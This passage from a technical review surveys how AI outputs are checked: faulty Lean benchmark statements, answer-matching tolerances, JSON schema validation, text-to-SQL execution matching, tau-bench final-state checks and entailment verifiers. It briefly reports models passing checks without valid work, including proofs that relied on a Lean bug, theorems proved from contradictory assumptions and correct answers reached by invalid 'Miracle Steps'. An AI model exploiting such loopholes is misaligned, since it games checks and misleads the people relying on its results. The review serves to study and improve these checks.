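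The number of findings is not the number of wrong problems, because many of the versions overlap, one problem can trigger several checks, and most findings are warnings about risky notation. For example, Lean defines 2 divided by 0 as 0, and in the natural numbers it also defines 2 minus 3 as 0. A statement that divides without excluding zero may therefore mean something unexpected, or it may be harmless. Of the findings, 398 have evidence that a machine can check, such as a counterexample or a proof that the assumptions contradict each other. ProverBench accounts for 208 of these, apparently in large part because its files declare statements as axioms, which a model could then cite as if they were proved.

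Faulty statements can raise or lower scores. An earlier version of one CombiBench problem assumed that a sequence had no period shorter than a given length, but Lean's definition made that assumption impossible to satisfy. A model could prove the theorem from the contradiction without doing any of the intended mathematics. In a ProverBench problem, the original English text swapped two variables, so even a perfect translation would have been false.

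Ammanamanchi and colleagues repaired 20 impossible problems to measure their effect. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three of the repaired problems and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Neither model had solved any of the originals. Statements that are too weak instead make problems easier to solve. An AI system called Aristotle found a trivial proof of a formal version of a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Until then, nobody had noticed that this version was easier than the one he had intended.

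Software can look for some of these faults. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a check that replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and reruns the same proof. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions probably contradict each other. The researchers added this check after a model translated a formal statement back into English and a judge called it faithful. A later review of the proof found that the statement's assumptions couldn't all be true.

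Such checks are precise but miss most errors. In *ProofPatch* (2026), automatic probes flagged 47 statements as faulty, 45 of them correctly, but caught only 5–8% of the unfaithful statements. The rest were consistent and true but expressed something other than the original problem, which a checker can't detect without access to that problem. A language model can compare the formal statement with the original problem, but it raises many false alarms. In the audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the labelled errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

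Errors in translating a new answer into formal statements also limit what a proof adds. Gupta and Joshi cite a method that translates answers this way and then tries to prove the statements. Its precision was 84.5%, so 15.5% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

The software around the kernel can fail too. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success even though the kernel had not checked a complete proof. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it, and the Lean community has released a stricter checker that limits which axioms and commands a proof may use.

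### An older dispute over program proofs

Computer scientists argued about the value of program proofs long before language models could write them. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading its proof, explaining it to colleagues and using the result in other work. Proofs about programs are long and tedious, so the three expected few people to read them and thought the proofs would never earn the same trust.

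Part of this objection doesn't apply, because a small kernel checks the proof and nobody has to read it to know that it is valid. Someone still has to read the specification, which can be more work than reading the code. In SWE-Proof, the median fix adds four lines, while the median file containing the specification, the translated fix and any proof is 100 to 151 lines long, depending on the verifier.

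De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also pointed out that requirements begin as informal ideas while programs are formal, so the step from one to the other can't be formal. For example, no proof could settle whether the user's proposal or the developers' test stated the requirement correctly in the scikit-learn specification.

James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof can show what a program does on an abstract machine that follows stated rules, but only observation can show whether a physical computer follows those rules. No proof can therefore guarantee what will happen when the program runs. His paper drew angry replies from researchers who thought he was attacking a claim that nobody in the field had made.

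SWE-Proof's axioms are similar assumptions about existing software, and the researchers tested them by running that software. The discount function needs such an assumption too. A proof that it charges exactly 90% of the total would normally use exact arithmetic, but Python stores 0.9 as a binary fraction that is very slightly off. The proof would be valid, but the program could still return a price that differs from the specified one in a distant decimal place.

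## How arithmetic and mathematical answers are checked

A program that checks numbers needs a rule for how much error to accept, because a price that is off in a distant decimal place is still right for a shop. Language models return text, so an answer checker also has to find the final answer in that text, rewrite it in a standard form and compare it with a reference answer. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that researchers still measure mathematical ability mainly by whether the final answer is correct.

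### From a written solution to a verdict

Suppose a model must find the probability that a fair coin lands heads, and the answer key gives 1/2. The model writes: "There are 2 equally likely outcomes and 1 of them is heads, so the probability is 0.5." A checker that takes the first number extracts 2, and one that takes the last extracts 0.5. To avoid this, many benchmarks have the model mark its answer, often with a command in LaTeX (a typesetting language for mathematics) that draws a box around it. If the model omits the box, a strict checker finds no answer and rejects the response. Gupta and Joshi report that the extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

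Loose extraction can also let wrong answers through. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* tested a deliberately careless checker that took the first number it found. This checker accepted 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 28, and a tighter numerical comparison cut it to zero. The study also found that math-verify, an open-source checker from the AI company Hugging Face, accepted all ten responses that mentioned the correct value in passing but never marked a final answer. A stricter checker rejected all ten but could read only 76% of the test responses, compared with 90% for math-verify.

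After extraction, the checker normalises the answer, for example by stripping spaces and units or replacing different commands for the same fraction with a single one. It then compares the result with the key in one or more of three ways. A string comparison requires the same characters. A numeric comparison calculates both values and allows a small difference. A symbolic comparison uses algebra software to subtract one expression from the other and check whether the result simplifies to zero.

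| Key | Model's answer | String | Numeric | Symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | No match | Match | Match |
| 1 − √2 | −√2 + 1 | No match | Match | Match |
| (1 − p²)/3 | (−p² + 1)/3 | No match | Can't compare, since p has no value | Match |
| 8% | 0.08 | No match | Match if the checker converts percentages | Match if the checker converts percentages |
| 2, 3 | 3, 2 | No match | Match if the checker ignores order | Match if the checker ignores order |

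The second row comes from *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026), which used a language model to find equivalent answers that exact matching had missed.

Whether the answers in the last two rows match depends on the question, so a checker given only the two answers can't determine it. If the question asks "what percentage?", a model may reasonably answer 8, but a checker that treats 8, 8% and 0.08 as equal will also accept an answer that is 100 times too large. The numbers 2 and 3 are the solutions of x² − 5x + 6 = 0 in either order, but as coordinates (2, 3) and (3, 2) are different points.

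Symbolic comparison also has limits. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can always decide whether an expression built from common functions, such as sines and exponentials, equals zero. In practice, a checker times out after a few seconds.

### How a tolerance accepts a wrong number

Many numeric comparisons use a relative tolerance, which allows an error in proportion to the size of the reference answer. With a tolerance of one part in 10,000, a checker accepts an answer *a* for a reference *r* if

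|*a* − *r*| ≤ 0.0001 × |*r*|

If the reference is 1,000, the allowed error is 0.1, so the checker rejects 1,001. If the reference is 10,000, the allowed error is 1, so the checker accepts 10,001. If the reference is 1,000,000, the checker accepts errors of up to 100.

Xin (2026) tested this in *Where the Verifier Fails* with 1,287 answers that were each wrong by one. A checker with this tolerance accepted 206 of them, a false positive rate of 16%. It accepted every answer whose reference was at least 10,000 and none of the others. Three other checkers rejected all 1,287.

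The same tolerance would be too loose for the invoice. On a total of 108.00, it allows an error of just over one cent, so 108.01 would pass. A count should match exactly, and a sum of money should match to the cent. A relative tolerance works better for measurements and long calculations where rounding errors build up.

### Why checkers mostly reject correct answers

Each rule in a checker recognises one kind of equivalence, and the checker rejects anything its rules don't cover, including correct answers in an unexpected form. A wrong answer passes only if it happens to match the key or a rule is too loose. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that over 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted on existing datasets were correct, but that the checkers recognised only 86% of correct answers on average.

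Xin measured how far this depends on the checker. The study took 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and rewrote them in ways that preserve their meaning, such as adding a full stop or an extra space. Any rejection was then a false negative, with no need for a person to judge it. The four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Xin describes the inputs as identical, but scored each configuration only on the kinds of rewrite it claims to handle. The published counts also allow a comparison on all 31,266 rewrites:

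| Configuration | Accepted, of rewrites it claims to handle | Accepted, of all rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Text clean-up, then string comparison | 95.2% | About 87% |
| String, then numeric, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| math-verify, reading LaTeX (the default) | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| math-verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | About 42% |

On the same inputs, the spread is therefore slightly wider than the published one, and the two best configurations are practically tied. The two math-verify configurations run the same software but disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, so a benchmark score can depend on a setting that its authors may not report.

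The second configuration failed only when it crashed or couldn't parse an answer. It never rejected a rewrite that it parsed, so it needs a better parser, not better rules for comparing answers.

Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in math-verify's default configuration. For example, it accepted one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. About half of the rewrites changed only whitespace or punctuation, which partly explains the high share. Models don't produce each kind of rewrite equally often, so the acceptance rates don't show how often the checkers reject models' real answers.

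*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined model answers that a rule-based checker, Prime Verifier, had rejected. A 7-billion-parameter model made four attempts at each of more than 250,000 problems, and the checker rejected about 226,000 responses that contained a properly marked answer. Two other language models compared each rejected answer with the key, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. The researchers checked 200 of those by hand and found one mistake.

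This figure is a share of the rejected responses, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all the model's responses. The model gave about a million responses, so if Prime Verifier accepted nearly all the others, it rejected roughly 10% of the correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result for another rule-based checker, which rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and accepted no wrong ones.

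The most common cause of the false rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the key. For one problem, the key was "Any odd number of participants" and the model answered "odd". The second most common cause was differences in formatting and notation, such as an answer of "k < −5" where the key had the interval (−∞, −5).

Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 159,000 labelled examples to recover such answers. It runs only when Prime Verifier rejects an answer, and it receives the question, the answer key and the answer being checked. TinyV added about 6% overhead to a training run. Because it can only overturn rejections, it can reduce false negatives but may add false positives. Some equivalences are also debatable. The researchers list 1.3% as equivalent to 1.27%, for example, which is right only if the question allows rounding.

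False rejections matter more as models improve. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and its checker rejects 10.4% of correct answers and every wrong one. Of 1,000 answers, the checker rejects about 94 correct ones and 100 wrong ones, so nearly half of the rejections are mistakes.

### Right arithmetic, wrong question

A correct calculation can still answer the wrong question. Suppose a coat costs 108 including 8% tax, and a customer asks for its price before tax. Here are three ways a model might answer:

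| Working | Calculation | Matches the key (100) | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 × 0.92 = 99.36 | Correct | No | Takes 8% off the price that includes tax |
| 108 − 8 = 100 | Correct | Yes | Treats 8% as an amount of 8 |
| 108 / 1.08 = 100 | Correct | Yes | Valid |

A calculator confirms the arithmetic in all three methods. If the model writes a program for the first method, the program will run without error and return 99.36, because the mistake is in the choice of calculation. Comparing the result with the answer key catches this mistake but can't distinguish the second method from the third, because both give the same answer. Changing the price to 216 would show that the second method is wrong, since it gives 208 instead of 200.

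Even when a model has understood the question, it can reach the correct answer through invalid reasoning. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, describe a problem that asked for every pair of functions satisfying an equation. The model tried two pairs that didn't work, then proposed the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it. Its answer matched the key, but it had checked the equation only for n = 1 and declared that there were no other solutions. It had also worked out f(f(n)) as n² instead of n.

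Four annotators found 131 flaws in solutions that reached correct answers, all from a 4-billion-parameter model whose training had rewarded only final answers. The most common flaw, with 34 cases, was using a step without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In 21 cases the model jumped to a correct result with no valid derivation, which the researchers call a "Miracle Step".

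Mang and colleagues then tested stronger models on 32 questions, chosen because every correct answer from the small model had rested on flawed reasoning. The stronger models also reached some of their correct answers through flawed reasoning: 4 of 29 for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. These rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary questions because of how the researchers chose the set, and each is based on fewer than 30 answers.

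In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), people read solutions step by step and found such flaws more often on harder benchmarks. In one case the model misread the problem's notation and still gave the right answer. The reviewers were allowed to ignore slips that didn't affect the answer, whereas Mang and colleagues counted 15 such slips among their 131 flaws, so the two studies' rates aren't directly comparable. The reviewers didn't examine models that reason at length before answering.

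Newer models may be less likely to reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites earlier work in which models gave correct answers about 16 percentage points more often than correct reasoning. In its own tests, the gap was smaller for the best and largest models.

### Answers that are easy to guess

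If the user needs only the answer, a lucky guess that matches a correct answer key is as good as any other correct answer. Guessing matters when someone uses the match to judge how the model reached the answer, or to predict whether it will get the next question right.

Suppose a valid method always gives the right answer, and an invalid one picks at random from *N* possible answers. A correct answer then multiplies the odds that the method was valid by *N*. If the odds start even, a correct answer raises the probability that the method was valid to 67% for a yes-or-no question and 80% for a question with four options. For AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the probability would rise to 99.9%.

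Real models don't guess at random, so the true figure is lower. Mang and colleagues asked their small model for an answer with no working and collected its 64 most likely candidates. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. For AIME, 64 different random guesses would include it only 6.4% of the time. The candidates included the correct answer for 83% of the problems where the model had made a Miracle Step, compared with 63% of those where its reasoning had other flaws. The researchers suspect that the model had memorised some answers in training, but this evidence is only a correlation.

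A matching answer is even weaker evidence when the model gets many attempts. When the small model made 1,024 attempts at each 2024 AIME problem, it gave the right answer at least once for about 58% of the problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, found a correct answer with sound reasoning for only 26.7%. Guessing a random whole number from 0 to 999 1,024 times would find the right answer about 64% of the time, so the 58% is very weak evidence of the model's ability.

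### When the answer key is wrong

An error in the answer key can make a checker reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. If the key to x² − 5x + 6 = 0 lists only 3, a checker that compares complete answers will reject "2, 3" and accept the incomplete answer "3".

When they rechecked rejected answers, Xu and colleagues found three questions with wrong answer keys. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong, to use as deliberately false labels. But 16.4% of these answers were correct and had been rejected because of an error in the answer key or the equivalence check. Neither result shows what share of all answer keys are wrong, because both studies started with answers that a checker had rejected.

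Mang and colleagues dropped about 1,000 of 10,000 training problems because Gemini's answers didn't match the reference answers. This removed some problems with wrong reference answers, but probably also some hard problems that Gemini had got wrong.

Even a small share of wrong answers in the answer key matters when a model is nearly perfect. If a model is right 98% of the time and 2% of the key's answers are wrong, about half of the model's recorded failures will be correct answers marked wrong.

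Some answers can be checked without an answer key. For example, substituting 2 and 3 into x² − 5x + 6 = 0 shows that both are solutions. Substitution alone doesn't rule out other solutions, but a quadratic equation has at most two, so these are the only ones.

### When a matching answer is strong evidence

A match is strong evidence that the answer is right if someone has independently checked the key, the checker reads only the marked answer, and the tolerance is smaller than any error that matters. For the coat, a match to the cent with a checked key of 100.00 confirms the pre-tax price. A mismatch is weaker evidence that the answer is wrong, especially if the model is usually right, and someone should check whether the two answers are equivalent before counting it as an error.

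To judge the model's method as well as its answer, a checker should use a question that is new to the model and hard to guess, and count only the first attempt. Asking several versions with different numbers makes it less likely that a wrong method gives the right answers by coincidence. If a model gives the right pre-tax prices for coats that cost 108, 216 and 75.60 with 8% tax included, it is almost certainly dividing by 1.08. This works because one formula solves every version. When a problem asks for a proof, there may be no final answer to compare, so someone has to check the reasoning.

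## How structured data, queries and rule-based decisions are checked

A record extracted from a document contains many values to check instead of one final answer. A program can reject some wrong records without knowing any of the correct values, but other errors can be found only by comparing the record with the document.

### Four levels of checking

A correct record of the clerk's invoice lists three items at 19.90 and one at 40.30. Each row of the table describes an error that the levels above it would miss.

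| Level | What a pass establishes | An error first caught here |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The text is valid JSON | A missing closing bracket |
| Schema | The required fields exist and have the right types | A quantity of "three" instead of 3 |
| Agreement between fields | Totals and other rules hold within the record | One item at 19.90 with a line total of 59.70 |
| Comparison with the source | The values match the document | One item at 59.70 |

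The model's actual error is in the last row. It passes the first three levels because one item at 59.70 costs the same as three at 19.90.

Besides checking types, a schema can require a quantity to be positive or a currency to come from a fixed list. But the standard JSON Schema language can't require the lines to add up to the total, so checking that fields agree takes separate code.

Comparison with the source is the hardest level to automate. A simple program could search the invoice for every value in the record. But the invoice probably prints 59.70 as the total for the three items, and it prints a quantity of 1 next to the item at 40.30, so the search would find both values and pass the record. A useful comparison has to look in the right place for each field, which takes a fixed page layout, a person or a second model, though a second model may misread the same line in the same way.

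### What constrained decoding guarantees

Developers can also prevent errors of form while the model is writing. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, then picks one. In constrained decoding, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid record and blocks the rest. If the schema requires the quantity to be a whole number, the program allows digits and blocks letters. It allows both 1 and 3, so it doesn't prevent the clerk's error.

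The constraint can itself cause an error. Suppose a delivery note lists "1 dozen" eggs and the model starts to copy the phrase. The program blocks "dozen" after the 1, so the model may end the field there and record a quantity of 1 instead of 12. A required field can also force a model to invent a value, such as a due date for an invoice that has none, unless the schema allows the field to be empty. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which simple forms of constrained decoding pushed models towards valid but worse output, and others in which strict formats reduced models' ability to reason.

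### Valid records with wrong values

Singh and colleagues measured form and content separately for 21 models. Each model received a text, a question and a schema, and had to return a JSON record. The texts were encyclopedia passages, text extracted from PDF documents, and meeting transcripts. The table shows the model with the most accurate values for each kind of text.

| Text | Model | Records that fit the schema | Values exactly right | Records entirely right |
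|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia passages | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 52.6% |
| PDF documents | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Meeting transcripts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% | Under 1% |

In one meeting, participants described a target market aged "15 to 35 years", but a model recorded "25 to 35". No schema could catch that mistake, because both are plausible text.

The value scores are probably too low, because the benchmark requires an exact match. A model that writes "United States" where the expected answer is "American" scores zero for that value, and so does one that lists the right items in a different order. The researchers also calculated a softer score based on shared words, but its formula gives the wrong answer "25 to 35" 57% of the credit when the expected answer is "15 to 35 years", and it still gives "United States" nothing. The models also ran with reasoning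 switched off or at its lowest setting, so they might do better in normal use.

The researchers repeated the 115 meeting tasks for three models with the provider enforcing the schema. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of records that fit the schema rose from 86.0% to 95.6%, and the share of correct values rose from 23.7% to 27.0%. Most of the gain in correct values comes from the scoring rule, which gives zero for every value in a record that breaks the schema. Among records that fit the schema, about 28% of the values were right both with and without enforcement. The other two models show the same pattern, with changes of less than one percentage point.

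Enforcement didn't always produce valid records either. GPT-5.4's share of valid records fell from 86.9% to 80.8%, a drop of seven records. One possible cause is the limit of 2,048 tokens per response, which could cut off a long record before its closing bracket.

*VAREX* (2026), a document-extraction benchmark, found that errors of form were the main cause of failure in models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. Some models returned a copy of the schema instead of the values. In the affected models, invalid output rose from 2–3% to 68–69% when the schema used reusable definitions, a standard feature of the schema language. Constrained decoding should help these small models more than larger ones, whose output already tends to fit the schema.

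### Instructions that a program can count

A program can also easily check some instructions about prose, such as a word limit or a word that must appear twice. IFEval, a benchmark that Google researchers published in 2023, uses 25 types of instruction like these. It reports a strict score and a loose one, which allows for formatting marks and opening lines such as "Sure, here it is" that might otherwise make a good answer fail.

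A text can follow instructions that a program checks by counting and still be useless. If a shop asks for a coat description of at most 50 words that uses "waterproof" twice, the text "Waterproof, waterproof" passes because the program only counts words, but it wouldn't help the shop sell the coat.

Models may also learn the specific instructions that a benchmark uses. IFBench, a 2025 successor to IFEval, tests models on types of instruction that IFEval doesn't include. Singh and colleagues cite its finding that models had overfitted the existing benchmarks, which means their scores overstated how well they would follow new instructions.

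Models can also write these checkers. In *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation*, Chen, Babikian and colleagues (2025) used models to turn plain-language rules about text into Python programs, and some of the checkers made no mistakes on test data. In one of their examples, an email address must contain exactly one "@", have a full stop somewhere after the "@", and not end with a full stop. A perfect checker for these rules would still accept "@.a", which nobody could use as an address. The researchers also point out that confirming a checker is valid code is much easier than confirming that it tests the right property.

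### Running a query and comparing the results

A database query is harder to judge by reading, because two different queries can mean the same thing. For example, a query can find the latest date in a table by selecting the maximum or by sorting the dates newest first and taking the first one. Benchmarks of text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question into an SQL database query, therefore mostly use *execution matching*. They run the model's query and a reference query on the same database and accept the model's query if the results match.

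Suppose the question is "How many customers have placed an order?" and the test database has this table of orders:

| Order | Customer |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ana |
| 2 | Ben |
| 3 | Carla |

The reference query counts different customers, and the model's query counts orders:

```
-- Reference query
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer) FROM orders

-- Model's query
SELECT COUNT(customer) FROM orders
```

Both return 3, so the model's query passes. If Ana places a second order, the reference query still returns 3 but the model's returns 4. The mistake didn't show on the test database because each customer had exactly one order. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) reports a real case in which a query missing a necessary `DISTINCT` passed because the database had no duplicates.

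The comparison rule can hide the same mistake. BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark, compares the two results as sets of rows, so it ignores repeated rows. If the question had asked for a list of customers, a query that listed Ana twice because she had two orders would still pass.

Execution matching can also reject good queries. If someone asks who the oldest customer is, a query that returns a name and an age doesn't match a reference that returns only the name. Queries that call an AI model from inside the database are harder to check this way, because the model's answers can vary. *The Stochastic Shift* found that, on a benchmark of such queries, execution matching accepted only 36% of the correct queries on one database system and 25% on another.

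Outside a benchmark, there is usually no reference query to compare a model's SQL against. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out that live users' questions don't come with one. Writing one for each question would defeat the purpose of asking a model.

### Testing on many databases

Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, proposed running each pair of queries on many databases. Their method chooses the databases in three steps:

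1. A program makes small changes to the reference query, such as replacing "at least 34" with "more than 34" or dropping a condition. This is mutation testing, applied to the reference instead of the model's query. The researchers made 94 altered queries per reference on average.
2. The program fills 1,000 databases with random data that fits the table structure. It also adds values from the reference query and values close to them, so that some people are aged 33, 34 and 35.
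3. It keeps a database only if that database separates the reference from an altered query that none of the databases kept so far could separate.

This left an average of 42 databases for each of the 1,034 questions in the development set of Spider, another text-to-SQL benchmark. In the customer example, one altered query could be the reference query without `DISTINCT`. The program would then keep a database in which some customer has two orders, and the model's query would fail on it.

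Zhong and colleagues used the databases to recheck the queries of 21 systems. On average, 6.5% of a system's queries had matched the reference on Spider's original database but failed on the larger set of databases. For the hardest questions, the figure was 11.0%. Both figures are shares of all queries, so the share of accepted queries that were wrong would be higher.

The method can still pass a wrong query or fail a correct one. If a question asks for dogs younger than average, a query that also includes dogs of exactly average age will pass unless some database contains such a dog. Random data can also break rules that hold in the real world. In a table of basketball games, the team with more points always wins, so a query can find the winner from the scores or from a column that lists the winner. A random database may list the losing team as the winner, which would make a correct query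 fail.

*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) replaces random generation with a search. It turns the two queries into logical conditions and uses an SMT solver to look for a database, with at most five rows per table, on which their results differ. It then runs both queries on that database to confirm the difference. Ten systems' scores fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points when SpotIt rechecked queries that had passed BIRD's own check. If SpotIt finds no such database, the queries might still differ on a larger one, or they might use features that the tool doesn't support.

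Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected 50 cases where the top-scoring system's query differed from the reference query, to see which was wrong. They judged the reference query to be wrong in most cases, the system's query in 26%, and the question to be ambiguous in 10%. If that sample is typical, the system's errors account for only about 3 points of its 12.5-point drop. On 36 questions, the queries of all ten systems had passed BIRD's check but differed from the reference, and the reference was wrong on 31 of these.

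In one case, the question asked how many male patients with a certain disease had not stayed in hospital. The reference query counted examinations, while the model's query counted each patient once. Both returned 2 on BIRD's database. The researchers call the question ambiguous because a hospital might want to count examinations to measure its workload, but the words "how many male patients" fit the model's query better.

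### Errors in the reference queries

Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, looked for such errors with an AI agent that examined each question and its reference query and ran its own queries on the database. Human experts then checked every problem the agent reported. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) from BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD, and in 76 of 121 (62.8%) from Spider 2.0-Snow. The Spider figure is for the reference queries as of August 2025, and the benchmark's maintainers have since updated them.

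These rates count ambiguous questions as well as wrong queries. About 30% of the faulty BIRD examples had an ambiguity, sometimes alongside another error. The most common problem in both benchmarks was annotators misunderstanding the data. In one Spider query the annotator had swapped longitude and latitude, and several others left out almost all of the last day of a date range because they stopped at midnight at the start of that day.

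Other audits of BIRD give different error rates. *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes a 15-day review of the development set that corrected 412 of its 1,534 examples, or about 27%. Jin and Zhu reviewed a random sample of 100 examples from the same set and changed 48. Some of the gap probably comes from how strictly each team treated ambiguity.

Jin and Zhu then ran 16 systems on the original and corrected versions of those 100 examples. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. In five of the examples where it gained credit, the annotator had left `DISTINCT` out of a count and CHESS had correctly included it. SFT CodeS-15B lost credit on two of those five because it had made the same mistake as the annotator.

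The rankings before and after correction correlated at only 0.32, where 1 means the same order. The small sample explains little of the change, because the uncorrected sample ranked the systems much as the full development set did, with a correlation of 0.85.

For six examples, the researchers also had to add data. One question asked for the slowest lap in a race, but the reference query sorted the times as text. Text sorting compares the first characters, so it puts "11:00" before "2:00", and the query would miss an 11-minute lap. The original data didn't expose this error, so the researchers added one.

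### Checking what an agent left behind

An AI agent that acts on a customer's behalf may change a database as well as query it. A *final-state check* compares the database as the agent left it with the state that correct actions would have produced. The benchmark tau-bench (2024) uses this method for simulated customer service in shops and airlines. It also checks whether the agent's replies contained the required information.

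Suppose a customer returns a coat and asks for a refund to the original card. The check passes if the order is marked as returned and the card has received 108.00, whatever steps the agent took. Because this check tests only the final state, it avoids false negatives like the bank verifier's, which came from a harmless query that read a record without changing it.

Checking only the final state also lets some bad behaviour pass. An agent could look up another customer's address along the way and still pass, because the lookup doesn't change the final state. An agent that made the refund correctly but told the customer to expect it in a year would also pass, unless the benchmark checked that part of the reply.

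An agent can also pass by doing nothing. If the shop's policy forbids the refund, the database should end up unchanged, so a check of its final state passes an agent that says nothing, even though the customer gets no explanation for the refusal. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reported that tau-bench counted empty responses as successes.

The expected state can also be too narrow. In one task from the successor benchmark, tau2-bench, the agent was supposed to refuse to change a basic economy flight. According to Anthropic's 2025 announcement of Claude Opus 4.5, the model upgraded the ticket first and then changed the flight, which the airline's policy allowed. The benchmark counted this as a failure, although the customer got what they wanted.

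### Checking decisions against written rules

Some decisions follow from rules that a program can apply exactly. Suppose a shop blocks a refund if the amount is over 500 and no manager has approved it, or if the order is more than 30 days old. The policy would then block a new customer's request for 600 back on a ten-day-old order without a manager's approval. If a model outputs "Blocked, because the customer is new", the decision is right but the reason is wrong, since the policy would treat a long-standing customer the same way.

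In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied checks on both a decision and the reason for it. They wrote access policies as programs that allow or block an AI agent's use of a tool. Each case has ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, and each feature has a few possible values. That gives 124,416 possible cases, few enough for a computer to work out the correct decision for every one.

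The computer can also find every *minimal sufficient reason* for a decision. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, but no longer does if any feature is removed from the set. For the blocked refund, the amount and the missing approval form such a set. An exact checker can then score an explanation by whether it cites the features that matter and leaves out the rest.

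The researchers compared this exact checker with faulty ones. When they removed one of the policy's eight rules from a checker's copy, it reached the wrong decision in 10.1% of the 124,416 cases, or about 12,600. Removing any one of the other seven caused errors in 2.3% to 6.1% of cases. In the shop example, a checker without the 30-day rule would accept a refund of 20 on a 40-day-old order and reject a model that correctly blocked it. The percentages count every combination of features equally, so the checker will be wrong more often if real requests often involve the missing rule.

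Another checker evaluated only the decision. The researchers gave it pairs of explanations that differed in quality and measured how often it ranked the worse one higher, counting a tie as half an error. Its error rate was 50.4%, about chance, because faithful and unfaithful explanations usually came with the same correct decision. The error rate was 48.8% on 14 real public policies that the researchers had converted into the same form.

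A third checker tested whether the cited features were enough to guarantee the decision. It ranked the worse explanation higher 20.8% of the time because it didn't penalise irrelevant features. An explanation that lists every feature of the case always passes this check, but it doesn't show the customer why the shop blocked the refund.

The exact checker can score reasons because the policy is short and the number of cases is finite. Like a formal proof, it can't account for a rule that nobody wrote down.

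## How entailment verifiers judge claims against a source

The summary of the clerk's invoice counts the 30 days for payment from the invoice date instead of from delivery. To catch this error, an entailment verifier has to compare the meaning of the summary with that of the invoice.

### Entailment, contradiction and neutral

An entailment verifier receives a source text and a claim and chooses one of three labels, a task researchers call natural language inference. The source *entails* the claim if anyone who accepts the source must also accept the claim. It *contradicts* the claim if the two can't both be true. If the source leaves the claim open, the label is *neutral*.

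| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| The buyer has 30 days from delivery to pay | Entailment |
| Payment is due before delivery | Contradiction |
| The buyer usually pays on time | Neutral |

The summary's own claim, that payment is due 30 days after the invoice date, is harder to label. If the goods arrived on the invoice date, both sentences could be true, so the strict label is neutral. Most readers would probably choose contradiction, because they expect an invoice to have only one payment rule. Either way, the invoice doesn't support the claim, and some benchmarks merge neutral and contradiction into "not supported".

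Neutral pairs are also hard for language models. *Math Natural Language Inference* (de Paiva, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 279 sentence pairs based on abstracts of mathematics papers. Most models did very well on entailment and contradiction. On the neutral pairs, Claude 3 was right 85% of the time, but Llama 3 was right only 48% of the time and labeled 35% of the pairs contradictions.

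A source can support a false claim. If the supplier typed 30 days by mistake when the contract allows 60, a summary that repeats the 30 days passes and one that gives the correct 60 fails. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* uses the term "grounded factuality" for support by a document, to distinguish it from other meanings of "hallucination". Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, warn that their verifier, HallDetect, measures consistency with the source, not real-world truth.

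### From a summary to a verdict

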